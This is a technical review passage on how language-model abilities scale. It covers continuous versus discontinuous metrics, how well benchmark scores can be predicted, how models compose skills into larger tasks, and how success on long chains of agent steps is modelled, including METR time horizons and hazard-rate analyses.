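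Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this is not progress on the task. On a four-option test whose answers are evenly distributed, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 0.25 gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 are better than guessing. By the same reasoning, they conclude that only the largest model in the LaMDA results of 2023 beat the guessing baseline on the four re-scored tasks. This conclusion depends on their inference that the earlier paper had divided each Brier score by the number of options.

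The two examination benchmarks are therefore good evidence that discontinuous scoring does not cause every flat start. The two mathematics benchmarks are weaker evidence, because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match. Scores also climbed gradually after the threshold, so the results show a bend in the curve more than a jump.

These results also don't count against the combined-skills explanation. Suppose a four-option question needs ten skills, and a model guesses whenever any of them fails. Its probability of choosing the right option is then 0.25 + 0.75 × P, where P is the product of the ten skill probabilities. As each skill improves from 0.5 to 0.7, this probability rises only from 0.251 to 0.271, a change that noise could easily hide. When each skill reaches 0.9, it is 0.51. Continuous metrics would therefore look flat at first and rise late, even though every skill had improved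 smoothly.

### How often larger models' scores are predictable

Researchers often cannot forecast benchmark results from small models, as they should be able to if smooth loss always implied a smooth score under a suitable metric. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier project, counting a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) met this test. Of the other 28, larger models did worse on some, and scores rose and then fell on others. Some were too noisy or had no trend, and the rest followed an S-shaped curve, which the paper labels "breakthrough". The 61 per cent of irregular tasks is therefore not an estimate of how common sharp transitions are.

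The shape of a curve also depended on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, showed a clean trend in one project and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer options. The yes/no benchmark BoolQ seemed to show no trend in one set of models, but only because those models' losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and acknowledge that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

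Multiple-choice scores can also change irregularly with scale because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced this effect in five model families and 12 benchmarks. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.02 but triples that of the only wrong option from 0.01 to 0.03. The right answer's share of the two falls from 50 to 40 per cent. On the science questions of ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Once the researchers rescaled the probabilities to add up to one over the available options, this was true of only 40 per cent. Using the Brier score did not restore the relationship.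 This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice to use continuous metrics, because a metric that changes smoothly with a model's probabilities can still change irregularly with scale.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report better results. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the accuracy Q on 12 benchmarks to

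−log Q = A ÷ C^α

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the 2023 formula for exact match with compute in place of parameters, though they chose it because it fitted the data. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that chance counts as zero. Predictions for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit were off by an average of 2 percentage points, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K. In these forecasts, however, they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were noisy. The forecasts therefore start after a model has left the flat stretch, and do not show whether one could have predicted its end.

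*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) addresses that harder problem by giving models extra training on the task itself. On MMLU and GSM8K, it reports successfully predicting where scores would rise above chance, using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the predictions required models trained with about half of the necessary compute.

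Some irregularity may come from poorly tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models from 4 million parameters upwards with many combinations of learning rate and other hyperparameters. The usual scaling law for loss did not appear when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but it was clearly visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so trying too few combinations can make small models look worse than they need to and exaggerate the gain at larger sizes. They also conclude from a literature review that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in benchmark scores but do not remove it.

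### A test on the log-probability scale

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. If success requires k parts with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, each conditional on the earlier parts having succeeded, then

−ln P = −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₖ

The total falls smoothly if every term does, but if one part forms abruptly, its term drops abruptly and the total drops by the same amount. The table compares ten skills that improve together with a case in which nine improve together while the tenth stays at 0.01 and then rises to 0.95.

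| Level of the improving skills | Success, ten smooth skills | −ln P | Success, nine smooth and one abrupt | −ln P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.002% | 10.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 5.1 | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3.6 | 0.04% | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2.2 | 12.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1.1 | 36.8% | 1.0 |

The two columns of success rates would look much the same on a small test. On the logarithmic scale, the ten smooth skills produce steps of 1.2 to 1.8, while the abrupt skill produces a single drop of 5.8.

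To apply the test, researchers must measure success rates far below 1 per cent. Hu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) by sampling answers to each question until one or two passed, up to about 100,000 attempts. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero had success rates of around 1 in 100,000. If each token's loss follows the same power law, a plot of log(−log P) against log N should be a straight line. The fit was close enough to predict the largest model's score on a set of programming problems with a reported deviation of 0.05 per cent.

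The curves for some tasks bent away from the line as success rose faster and faster, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They reject multi-step reasoning as the explanation and suggest that the acceleration may come from several circuits, parts of a network that each carry out a computation. The algebra supports the rejection if every step's loss follows a power law. The fast-improving terms shrink first and leave the slow ones, so a product of power laws can bend only towards slower progress on this plot. But skills that follow logistic curves bend the other way, because such a skill's −ln p falls linearly with the logarithm of scale far below its midpoint and exponentially above it. An accelerating curve therefore rules out a product of power laws but not a product of smooth logistic skills.

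Averaging over questions can also mislead, because when some questions are easy and others hard, the average can curve even if each question follows a straight line. It is safer to examine questions individually, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Their sampling method works only where guessing almost never succeeds. On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses obscure small values of P, and one has to subtract the guessing rate before taking the logarithm, which leaves very noisy estimates near chance.

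A smooth curve is harder to interpret than a step. The log-probability of the correct text can improve because a model has learned the answer's format or which words are common, and these gains can hide a late change in the ability itself. A step that persists on individual questions, across closely spaced checkpoints of one run, is stronger evidence that something new has formed. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have observed sharp transitions within single runs, both in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples. Zhao and colleagues found that continuous metrics could separate training runs into two clusters (discussed in a later section).

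Even a clear step fits either leading explanation, because a network might learn one ordinary skill quickly or reorganise its whole representation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends varying the metric, prompts and question difficulty, then looking inside the network for a quantity that changes before the visible jump.

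## Whether mastering the parts gives mastery of the whole

The product formula assumes that a model can use its skills together as well as it can use them one at a time. A correction factor c shows how far a real task departs from this:

P = c × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The terms p₁ to pₖ are the success rates on the parts when researchers test them separately. If success on each part is independent of the others and combining them adds no difficulty, c is 1. It is above 1 if failures cluster on the same attempts, and below 1 if the skills interfere with each other. If c rose quickly during training, success on a composite task would rise sharply even though every sub-skill had improved slowly.

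### The order in which models learn parts and wholes

A model should not master a task before it masters the skills the task needs. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as translating a word or giving a verb's -ing form, and chained some of them into 38 composite tasks. One composite task asks for the -ing form in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of several open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where exact-match accuracy passed 80 per cent.

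The models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Copying a string came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task came no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in 3 it came before both.

This is evidence that composite tasks depend on their parts, but it does not show that success rates multiply. If a task requires every part, its success rate cannot exceed that of its weakest part, whether or not successes on the parts are independent. The composite therefore cannot pass 80 per cent before all its parts do. A test of multiplication would compare the composite's accuracy with the product of its parts' accuracies at each checkpoint.

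The count of 54 also relies on a lenient criterion. A composite counts as in order if it passes at the same checkpoint as its parts, and the checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. A composite that never passes also counts as in order, and the tasks that required reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training.

The 22 exceptions suggest that some of the separate tests did not measure the skill that the composite required. If they had, the composite's accuracy could have exceeded that of its parts only by chance. All three cases in which the composite appeared before both parts involved naming a first letter. The sample question for that skill gives a whole sentence, while the composites give a single word, so the separate test may have been harder than the same step within the composite.

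The order in which models learn tasks remains partly consistent under a relative accuracy threshold, although Liu, Sun and colleagues write that it is consistent only under a fixed one. When they counted a task as learned once a model reached half, or 80 per cent, of its own best score on that task, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for one pair of models it was as low as 0.08. A relative threshold is flawed because a model whose best score is 10 per cent can pass at 5 per cent. A fixed threshold can inflate the correlation when every model fails the same tasks, because tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its ranking.

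They also tried to predict each composite task's training curve from the curves of other tasks, giving most weight to tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. Simple tasks alone predicted the shape of a composite's curve fairly well but its height poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions missed the true accuracy by an average of about 0.105 when the other tasks included composites, and by 0.240 when they were all simple. The correlation between predicted and actual curves changed much less (the mean r² fell from 0.75 to 0.69), and for two of the nine models it rose.

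Liu, Sun and colleagues conclude that composite tasks share something that their parts lack. That is plausible, but removing the composites also left the method with fewer and less similar curves to learn from. The method cannot forecast abilities that no model has yet, because it needs examples of correct answers to locate a task's internal activity.

### A theory in which combinations keep pace with single skills

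We cannot infer from the order of learning how much later a combination of skills should appear. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, is the source of the earlier estimate that a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine. It represents language as a graph, with skills on one side, pieces of text on the other, and a line from each text to every skill needed to understand it. One example is a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To understand it, a reader must work out who "they" are, recognize that "because" introduces a reason, and know something about councils and demonstrations.

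The theory assumes that each text needs exactly k skills and that these are chosen at random. It also assumes that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a text, and that errors on them closely track the model's excess loss. Excess loss is the cross-entropy minus the unavoidable unpredictability of language.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of the texts. A skill's error rate is the share of its texts on which the model makes a mistake. The average skill has an error rate of θ, but the mistakes could all fall on texts that need the same few skills. Random links limit this concentration, because they spread each skill over many unrelated texts. At least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ if

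H(θ) < kθ × [αβ ln β + (1 − αβ) ln((1 − αβ) ÷ (1 − α))]

where H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ), β is greater than 1 and αβ is less than 1. For example, let the model make mistakes on 10 per cent of texts. If each text needs eight skills, at least 80 per cent of skills have an error rate no higher than about 31 per cent. If each text needs sixteen, the limit falls to about 24 per cent.

To extend the guarantee from single skills to groups of m skills, Arora and Goyal join m texts into one longer piece, which contains k random groups of m skills. A piece counts as wrong if the model makes a mistake in any of its texts, so the error rate can be up to m times that of single texts. If the model's excess loss falls by a factor of m, the error rate for the longer pieces returns to θ, and the guarantee for groups of m skills matches the one for single skills. In the scaling law they use, ten times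 more parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss, which gives the estimate of a tenfold increase for each doubling of m.

This seems to conflict with the product formula, in which competence is always lower on pairs than on single skills, but much of the conflict comes from how the theory defines competence. A model's competence on a single skill is its success rate on texts that need that skill and k − 1 others chosen at random. If each text needs eight skills, and each skill works independently 95 per cent of the time, the model succeeds on any given text with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent. Its competence is therefore 66 per cent on a single skill, a pair or a group of four. Competence on combinations thus matches competence on single skills even when success rates simply multiply. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because a mistake counts against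 every skill the text needs.

The scaling estimate also agrees with the product when errors are small. If each skill fails with a small probability ε, m independent skills all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^m, or roughly 1 − mε. To keep this probability constant as m grows, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/m, the same trade-off as in the theory. The theory's guarantee, however, doesn't require skills to fail independently.

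The weakest assumption in Arora and Goyal's theory is that skills occur together at random. Real text doesn't fit this, since a legal judgment needs more legal skills than a recipe does. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or news, but their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each one. Liu, Sun and colleagues object that the theory leaves open what the basic skills are and how they combine in practice. It also doesn't predict a sudden rise in performance on most tasks, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Other theories, covered in a later section, link skills directly to each other and do produce a threshold.

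The theory implies that models can combine skills in ways absent from their training data, because the possible combinations far outnumber the texts. Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, designed a test of this in *Skill-Mix* (2023). The test, SKILL-MIX, randomly draws k skills from a list of 101, such as metaphor or the red herring, and one of 100 topics, such as sewing. The model must write a few sentences on the topic that illustrate all k skills. For k = 5 there are about 79 million possible sets of skills, each of which can be paired with any of the 100 topics. A language model grades the answers, and people check some of the grades.

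Most chatbots of 2023 struggled to combine three skills (k = 3), while GPT-4 did reasonably well at k = 5. Yu and colleagues estimated from the frequency of the skills and topics in ordinary text that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers at k = 5 used a combination absent from its training data. These models are now obsolete, but the result is good evidence that a language model can combine skills in new ways.

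It is weaker evidence about how success depends on k. Answers must also be short, and GPT-4 broke the length limit in one of the paper's own examples, so an answer can fail without missing a skill. GPT-4 also graded its own answers. The choice of skills also matters, since leaving out 17 common skills made the test much harder for most models. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), trains models on texts that combine up to three skills and tests them on up to five. It notes that two rhetorical skills may be easier to combine than a rhetorical and a logical one. If so, c has no single value for a given k. The chatbots came from different developers and differed in much more than size, so their scores can't test the claim about tenfold increases in scale.

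### Skills that work alone but not together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an experiment in which c was close to zero. The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and taught it new skills as soft prompts, which are blocks of 20 learned vectors placed before the input instead of a written instruction. They trained blocks for six operations on strings of digits, using four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that had already learned some other digit operations. One block shifts every digit a place to the left, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. The researchers never combined new blocks with each other during training.

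The researchers then placed two blocks before the input and asked the model for the final string in a single call. Average accuracy over 27 ordered pairs of skills was between 0.9 and 6.4 per cent, depending on the model. When they instead made two calls, passing the output of the first skill to the second, accuracy was between 88 and 100 per cent. The 88 per cent figure comes from the largest model, where one skill had failed to train, and it rises to 98 per cent without that run. For skills that edit a name or a total in a record, accuracy was 1.1 to 7.6 per cent in one call and 99 to 100 per cent in two.

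For record editing, the researchers included only pairs in which each skill scored at least 90 per cent on its own. If failures were independent, the joint success rate would be at least 81 per cent, and it would be at least 80 per cent even if the two skills never failed on the same item. The observed rates are far lower, so dependence between failures cannot explain them, and the skills must have worked much worse when combined. On digits, the joint success rate for each of the 27 pairs was significantly below the product of the separate rates on every model.

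A control experiment counts against the idea that these models need the extra computation and written intermediate result of two calls to apply two operations. The researchers paired each digit block with operations that the model already knew and that had appeared next to the block during training. Median accuracy in a single call was 100 per cent, in both orders and on all four models, although on the 1.5-billion-parameter model about a quarter of the combinations scored below 90 per cent when the familiar operation came first. The familiar operations differed from the new blocks both in having appeared next to the blocks during training and in how the model had learned them, so the control cannot show which difference matters.

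A further experiment, which the researchers designed after seeing the main results, suggests that training mostly taught the models to combine particular blocks, with little carry-over to other blocks for the same operations. On two models, they retrained each skill next to other learned blocks, and median accuracy with those partners reached 98 and 95 per cent. When they replaced the partners with newly trained blocks that performed the same operations with at least 90 per cent accuracy on their own, the medians fell to 13 and 0.5 per cent.

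In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, skills develop together in the same weights, and many texts give practice in combining them. The experiment therefore shows that c can be near zero when the parts are almost perfect, but not that this is common.

It also shows that c can rise while the parts barely change. On three of the models, the researchers retrained the second block of each pair on correct examples of the combination while rehearsing its original task. With 1,024 examples, 26 of 27 pairs on each model reached 95 per cent, and at the largest numbers of examples no skill lost more than 5 points on its own. The product of the separate scores cannot explain this rise in the composite score, which started from almost nothing. The retraining transferred poorly, however. In a test on one model, accuracy was 90 per cent on the pairs used in retraining but 10 per cent when an unfamiliar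 skill came first.

### When a model knows both facts but misses the answer

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures how often models fail to combine knowledge and skills acquired in ordinary training. One of its 18 tasks gives a book's title and asks for the author's year of birth. A model may correctly name the book's author and, when asked separately, give that person's birth year, yet get the year wrong when it has to answer the combined question directly. The compositionality gap is the share of such failures among the questions whose separate steps the model gets right. One minus the gap is therefore a rough measure of c.

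On four tasks with 100 questions each, the gap shrank from 72 to 39 per cent as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. By this measure, c rose from 0.28 to 0.61. In the OLMo 2 family, the gap shrank from 74 to 49 per cent between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Neither family shows a jump, although averaging over four tasks could hide a jump in one of them.

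The difficulty of combining steps also varied widely between tasks. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on 20 to 100 per cent of the questions whose steps it could do separately, depending on the task. The share of a task's questions on which it got every step right did not predict the share on which it also got the combination right (r² = 0.00).

Models did better when they could write out intermediate steps. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, had a gap of 18 per cent, compared with 49 for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31 per cent, compared with 41 for its counterpart. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that the causes are hard to identify for OpenAI's models because they are proprietary. All four models are well behind current systems.

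A deeper problem for the product formula is that a model may not carry out the separate steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the logit lens, a method that converts the activity at each layer into words as if that layer were the last. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite became visible before the Spanish answer. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, no trace of the director appeared. For most questions, the intermediate result was either clearly visible or clearly absent, and its visibility was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). It was more often absent on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the model's encoding of the question gave a close match to its encoding of the answer.

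The logit lens reveals only information in a form close to the output vocabulary, so the model could have represented the director in some other form. But if a model can go straight from film to year, its success on the task does not depend on its success at naming directors. This offers another explanation for why models learned some composite tasks before their parts.

A model must also recognise that a task has two parts. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models prompts with examples of two simple tasks and of their combination. One combination replaces two words with their opposites and swaps them, so that "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor". More examples of the combination raised accuracy on it, but more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent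 on average when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two tasks, and did so more often when the prompt had more examples of that task.

### Why some tasks lose more than others

A much lower score on wholes than on parts does not by itself prove that combining is difficult. *CDR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions for cleaning and labelling text, has four kinds of task with answers from human annotators. Averaged over models and these tasks, the success rate was 58.8 per cent on single operations and 30.8 per cent on combinations. The gap was 51 percentage points for rating a text on several criteria, 29 for removing personal information, 28 for safety labels, and only 4 for finding and correcting false statements.

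These differences partly follow from how the parts relate to each other. If a model gets each of four ratings right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right 41 per cent of the time, a gap of 39 points with c equal to 1. But with false statements, the steps build on each other. A model that corrects an error has normally found it already, so failures overlap and the success rate on the whole task is close to that of the hardest step. The benchmark paper similarly describes the later, finer steps as the bottleneck.

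Most of the benchmark consists of instructions with exact, rule-based answers, and some scores on these were higher than multiplying the success rates for single transformations would suggest. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds with at least one of three wordings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 30.3 per cent of single transformations and 22.7 per cent of the combinations that didn't test order. Multiplying its average rate for single transformations would give 9 per cent for combinations of two, and less for longer ones. The higher score does not mean that combining made the work easier. If three operations in ten always succeeded and the rest always failed, combinations made only of the reliable ones would always succeed. The single and combined tests also use different questions, so their averages cannot give a value for c.

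The order of the steps adds further difficulty. On combinations where swapping two transformations changes the result, GPT-5.4 solved 14.0 per cent of the individual tasks, and it solved both orders in only 4.9 per cent of groups. When an instruction included a rule for keeping or rejecting a document, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62 per cent of the time if the rule came first and 15 per cent if it came last. Part of that gap arises because a document rejected at the start needs no editing.

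Success also fell as the number of operations grew, and three representative models solved almost no combinations of more than five transformations. The designers had switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, because developers often clean text in bulk and want cheap, fast models. With reasoning on, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 gained 19.6 points on the tasks with a rule for rejecting documents, but gains were smaller on tasks made difficult by the order of transformations.

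## Long tasks as chains of steps that must all succeed

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running code or opening web pages, and reading the results. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with the same probability p whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ, which is the product formula for skills with every factor equal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to ask how many steps H a task can have before success falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln p = ln s, so

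H = ln s ÷ ln p

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

When the accuracy of each step, p, is close to 1, the task length that a model completes half the time, H, is about 0.69 ÷ (1 − p). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the error rate tenfold and so makes H about ten times as long. The same gain would hardly show on a test of single steps. As Sinha and colleagues point out, steady exponential growth in H therefore needs smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. Going from 64 steps to 128 takes an extra 0.54 percentage points, and going from 128 to 256 takes only 0.27, so progress can look slow on short questions while H keeps doubling.

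### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test whether accuracy stays constant along a chain of steps. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the researchers supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Since the model already had the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), its mistakes were failures of execution.

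They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models, an effect they call self-conditioning. They counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its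 previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the effect isn't just old mistakes being carried forward.

Self-conditioning violates independence, but it can't explain why the chains were so short, because H counts only runs without a mistake and self-conditioning begins after the first mistake. The first mistakes must come from the length of the text or the difficulty of the steps. Self-conditioning matters more for practical agents, which can often repair an error. Sinha and colleagues estimate from annotated failures on three agent benchmarks that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though their criterion was loose enough to include most cases of an agent repeating itself.

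Combining the operations also made them harder. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers that the researchers supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. In the previous section's terms, the correction factor c was below 1.

Reasoning before answering changed the results a great deal. When they reasoned first, models from the Qwen3 family were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because developers train such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success on the task, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Reasoning also let models do more within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed to add four values when it had to answer directly,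 while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 could add more than 100. That jump came from a change in how the model works, so it is poorly described as a slight improvement in each step.

Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the steps were independent, this fivefold gap would correspond to accuracies per step of 99.990 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.948 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

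### Task length in human time

Practical tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so the research organisation METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on a suite of mostly software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

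S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person t minutes, and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long the agent runs. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

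Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a simpler curve would do. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, provided it has not failed already. This chance is its hazard rate. Success then halves with every additional h minutes:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50 per cent horizon becomes a half-life, as in radioactive decay, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps. Under it, an agent's 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon about one sixty-ninth. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 per cent horizon at 59 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 15, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of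 many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

Human performance fell more slowly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also noted that averaging over people of different ability would produce the same slow decline, and that averaging over tasks of different difficulty could produce it for AI agents.

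### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

This is the Weibull curve from survival analysis. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, with no clear relation between κ and model size. He concluded that both models and people become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, and that this effect is stronger in people.

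In February, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a constant rate predicts 93 per cent success on six-minute tasks and 0.4 per cent on eight-hour tasks. With κ at 0.6, the figures are 84 and 9 per cent. But the Weibull curve fitted the data no better than METR's own, and its 99 per cent horizons are about a twentieth as long, so Ord calls those horizons "deeply uncertain".

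The curve does not establish that the hazard rate falls during a task, because averaging over tasks of different difficulty can make constant hazard rates look like a falling one. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and each task has a constant hazard rate. Average success is then 73 per cent on tasks of 15 minutes, 58 per cent at 30 minutes, 36 per cent at two hours and 25 per cent at four. The apparent failure rate drops from 27 per cent in the first quarter of an hour to about 4 per cent per quarter-hour between the second and fourth hours. It drops because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, even though the agent never becomes more reliable during a task.

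Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves this in general. If β is at most 1 in METR's curve, some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates reproduces the curve exactly. The paper also proves a wider result for hazard rates that change during a task. Let k be the shape of the hazard within a single task, where k is below 1 if the rate falls and above 1 if it rises. If tasks differ only by a multiplier on their hazard, every k from β upwards can produce the same curve. The same holds for a Weibull curve with κ in place of β. Hamilton's values therefore show only that k is at least κ, so the rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind would not settle which.

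Zhao solves this by comparing several runs of the same task. If the hazard rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally demanding two-hour task, so the chance that both succeed equals the average success rate at two hours. If the rate falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so the single task with the matching success rate is longer than two hours. If the rate rises, that task is shorter than two hours. In general, the chance that both runs of a t-minute task succeed equals S(2^(1/k) × t), so comparing the two curves gives an estimate of 1/k, which is below 1 when the rate rises.

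Zhao applied this to METR's two public releases, which have 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. No model's 95 per cent interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the data give no evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older release, every interval from runs launched at different times lay entirely below 1. The estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54). By that estimate, GPT-5 would succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task about as often as in a single attempt at a 74-minute task.

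The results from the newer release are less clear. Nine of its ten strongest models had intervals below 1 in the basic analysis. Only five had enough runs from different times for the stricter analysis, and three of those had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten had an interval below 1. Nor did any of the six models that could be analysed using only tasks with estimated times.

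These results rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify:

- Runs of the same task must be independent once we know how hard the task is. If runs share a cause of failure, such as a fault in the testing software, they agree too often, and the method wrongly suggests a rising rate. Comparing runs from different times removes only faults confined to one batch.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and the choice of which tasks to rerun must not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length.
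- METR's curve must have the right shape, since the estimator relies on it.
- A one-hour task must behave like the first hour of a longer one. METR never tested the same task at two lengths, so nothing in its data bears on this.

Without the last assumption, a low 1/k could also mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. The intervals are also not corrected for the number of comparisons. The evidence for a rising rate is at most suggestive. The impossibility result is the most secure part, because it follows from classical theorems. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and reports having checked the proofs and results.

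Low values of 1/k make it more likely that agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. If 1/k were zero, an agent would solve each task either always or never. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent predicted under independence. If most failures were random slips at individual steps, repeated runs should have mixed results more often.

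### Where METR's measurements stand

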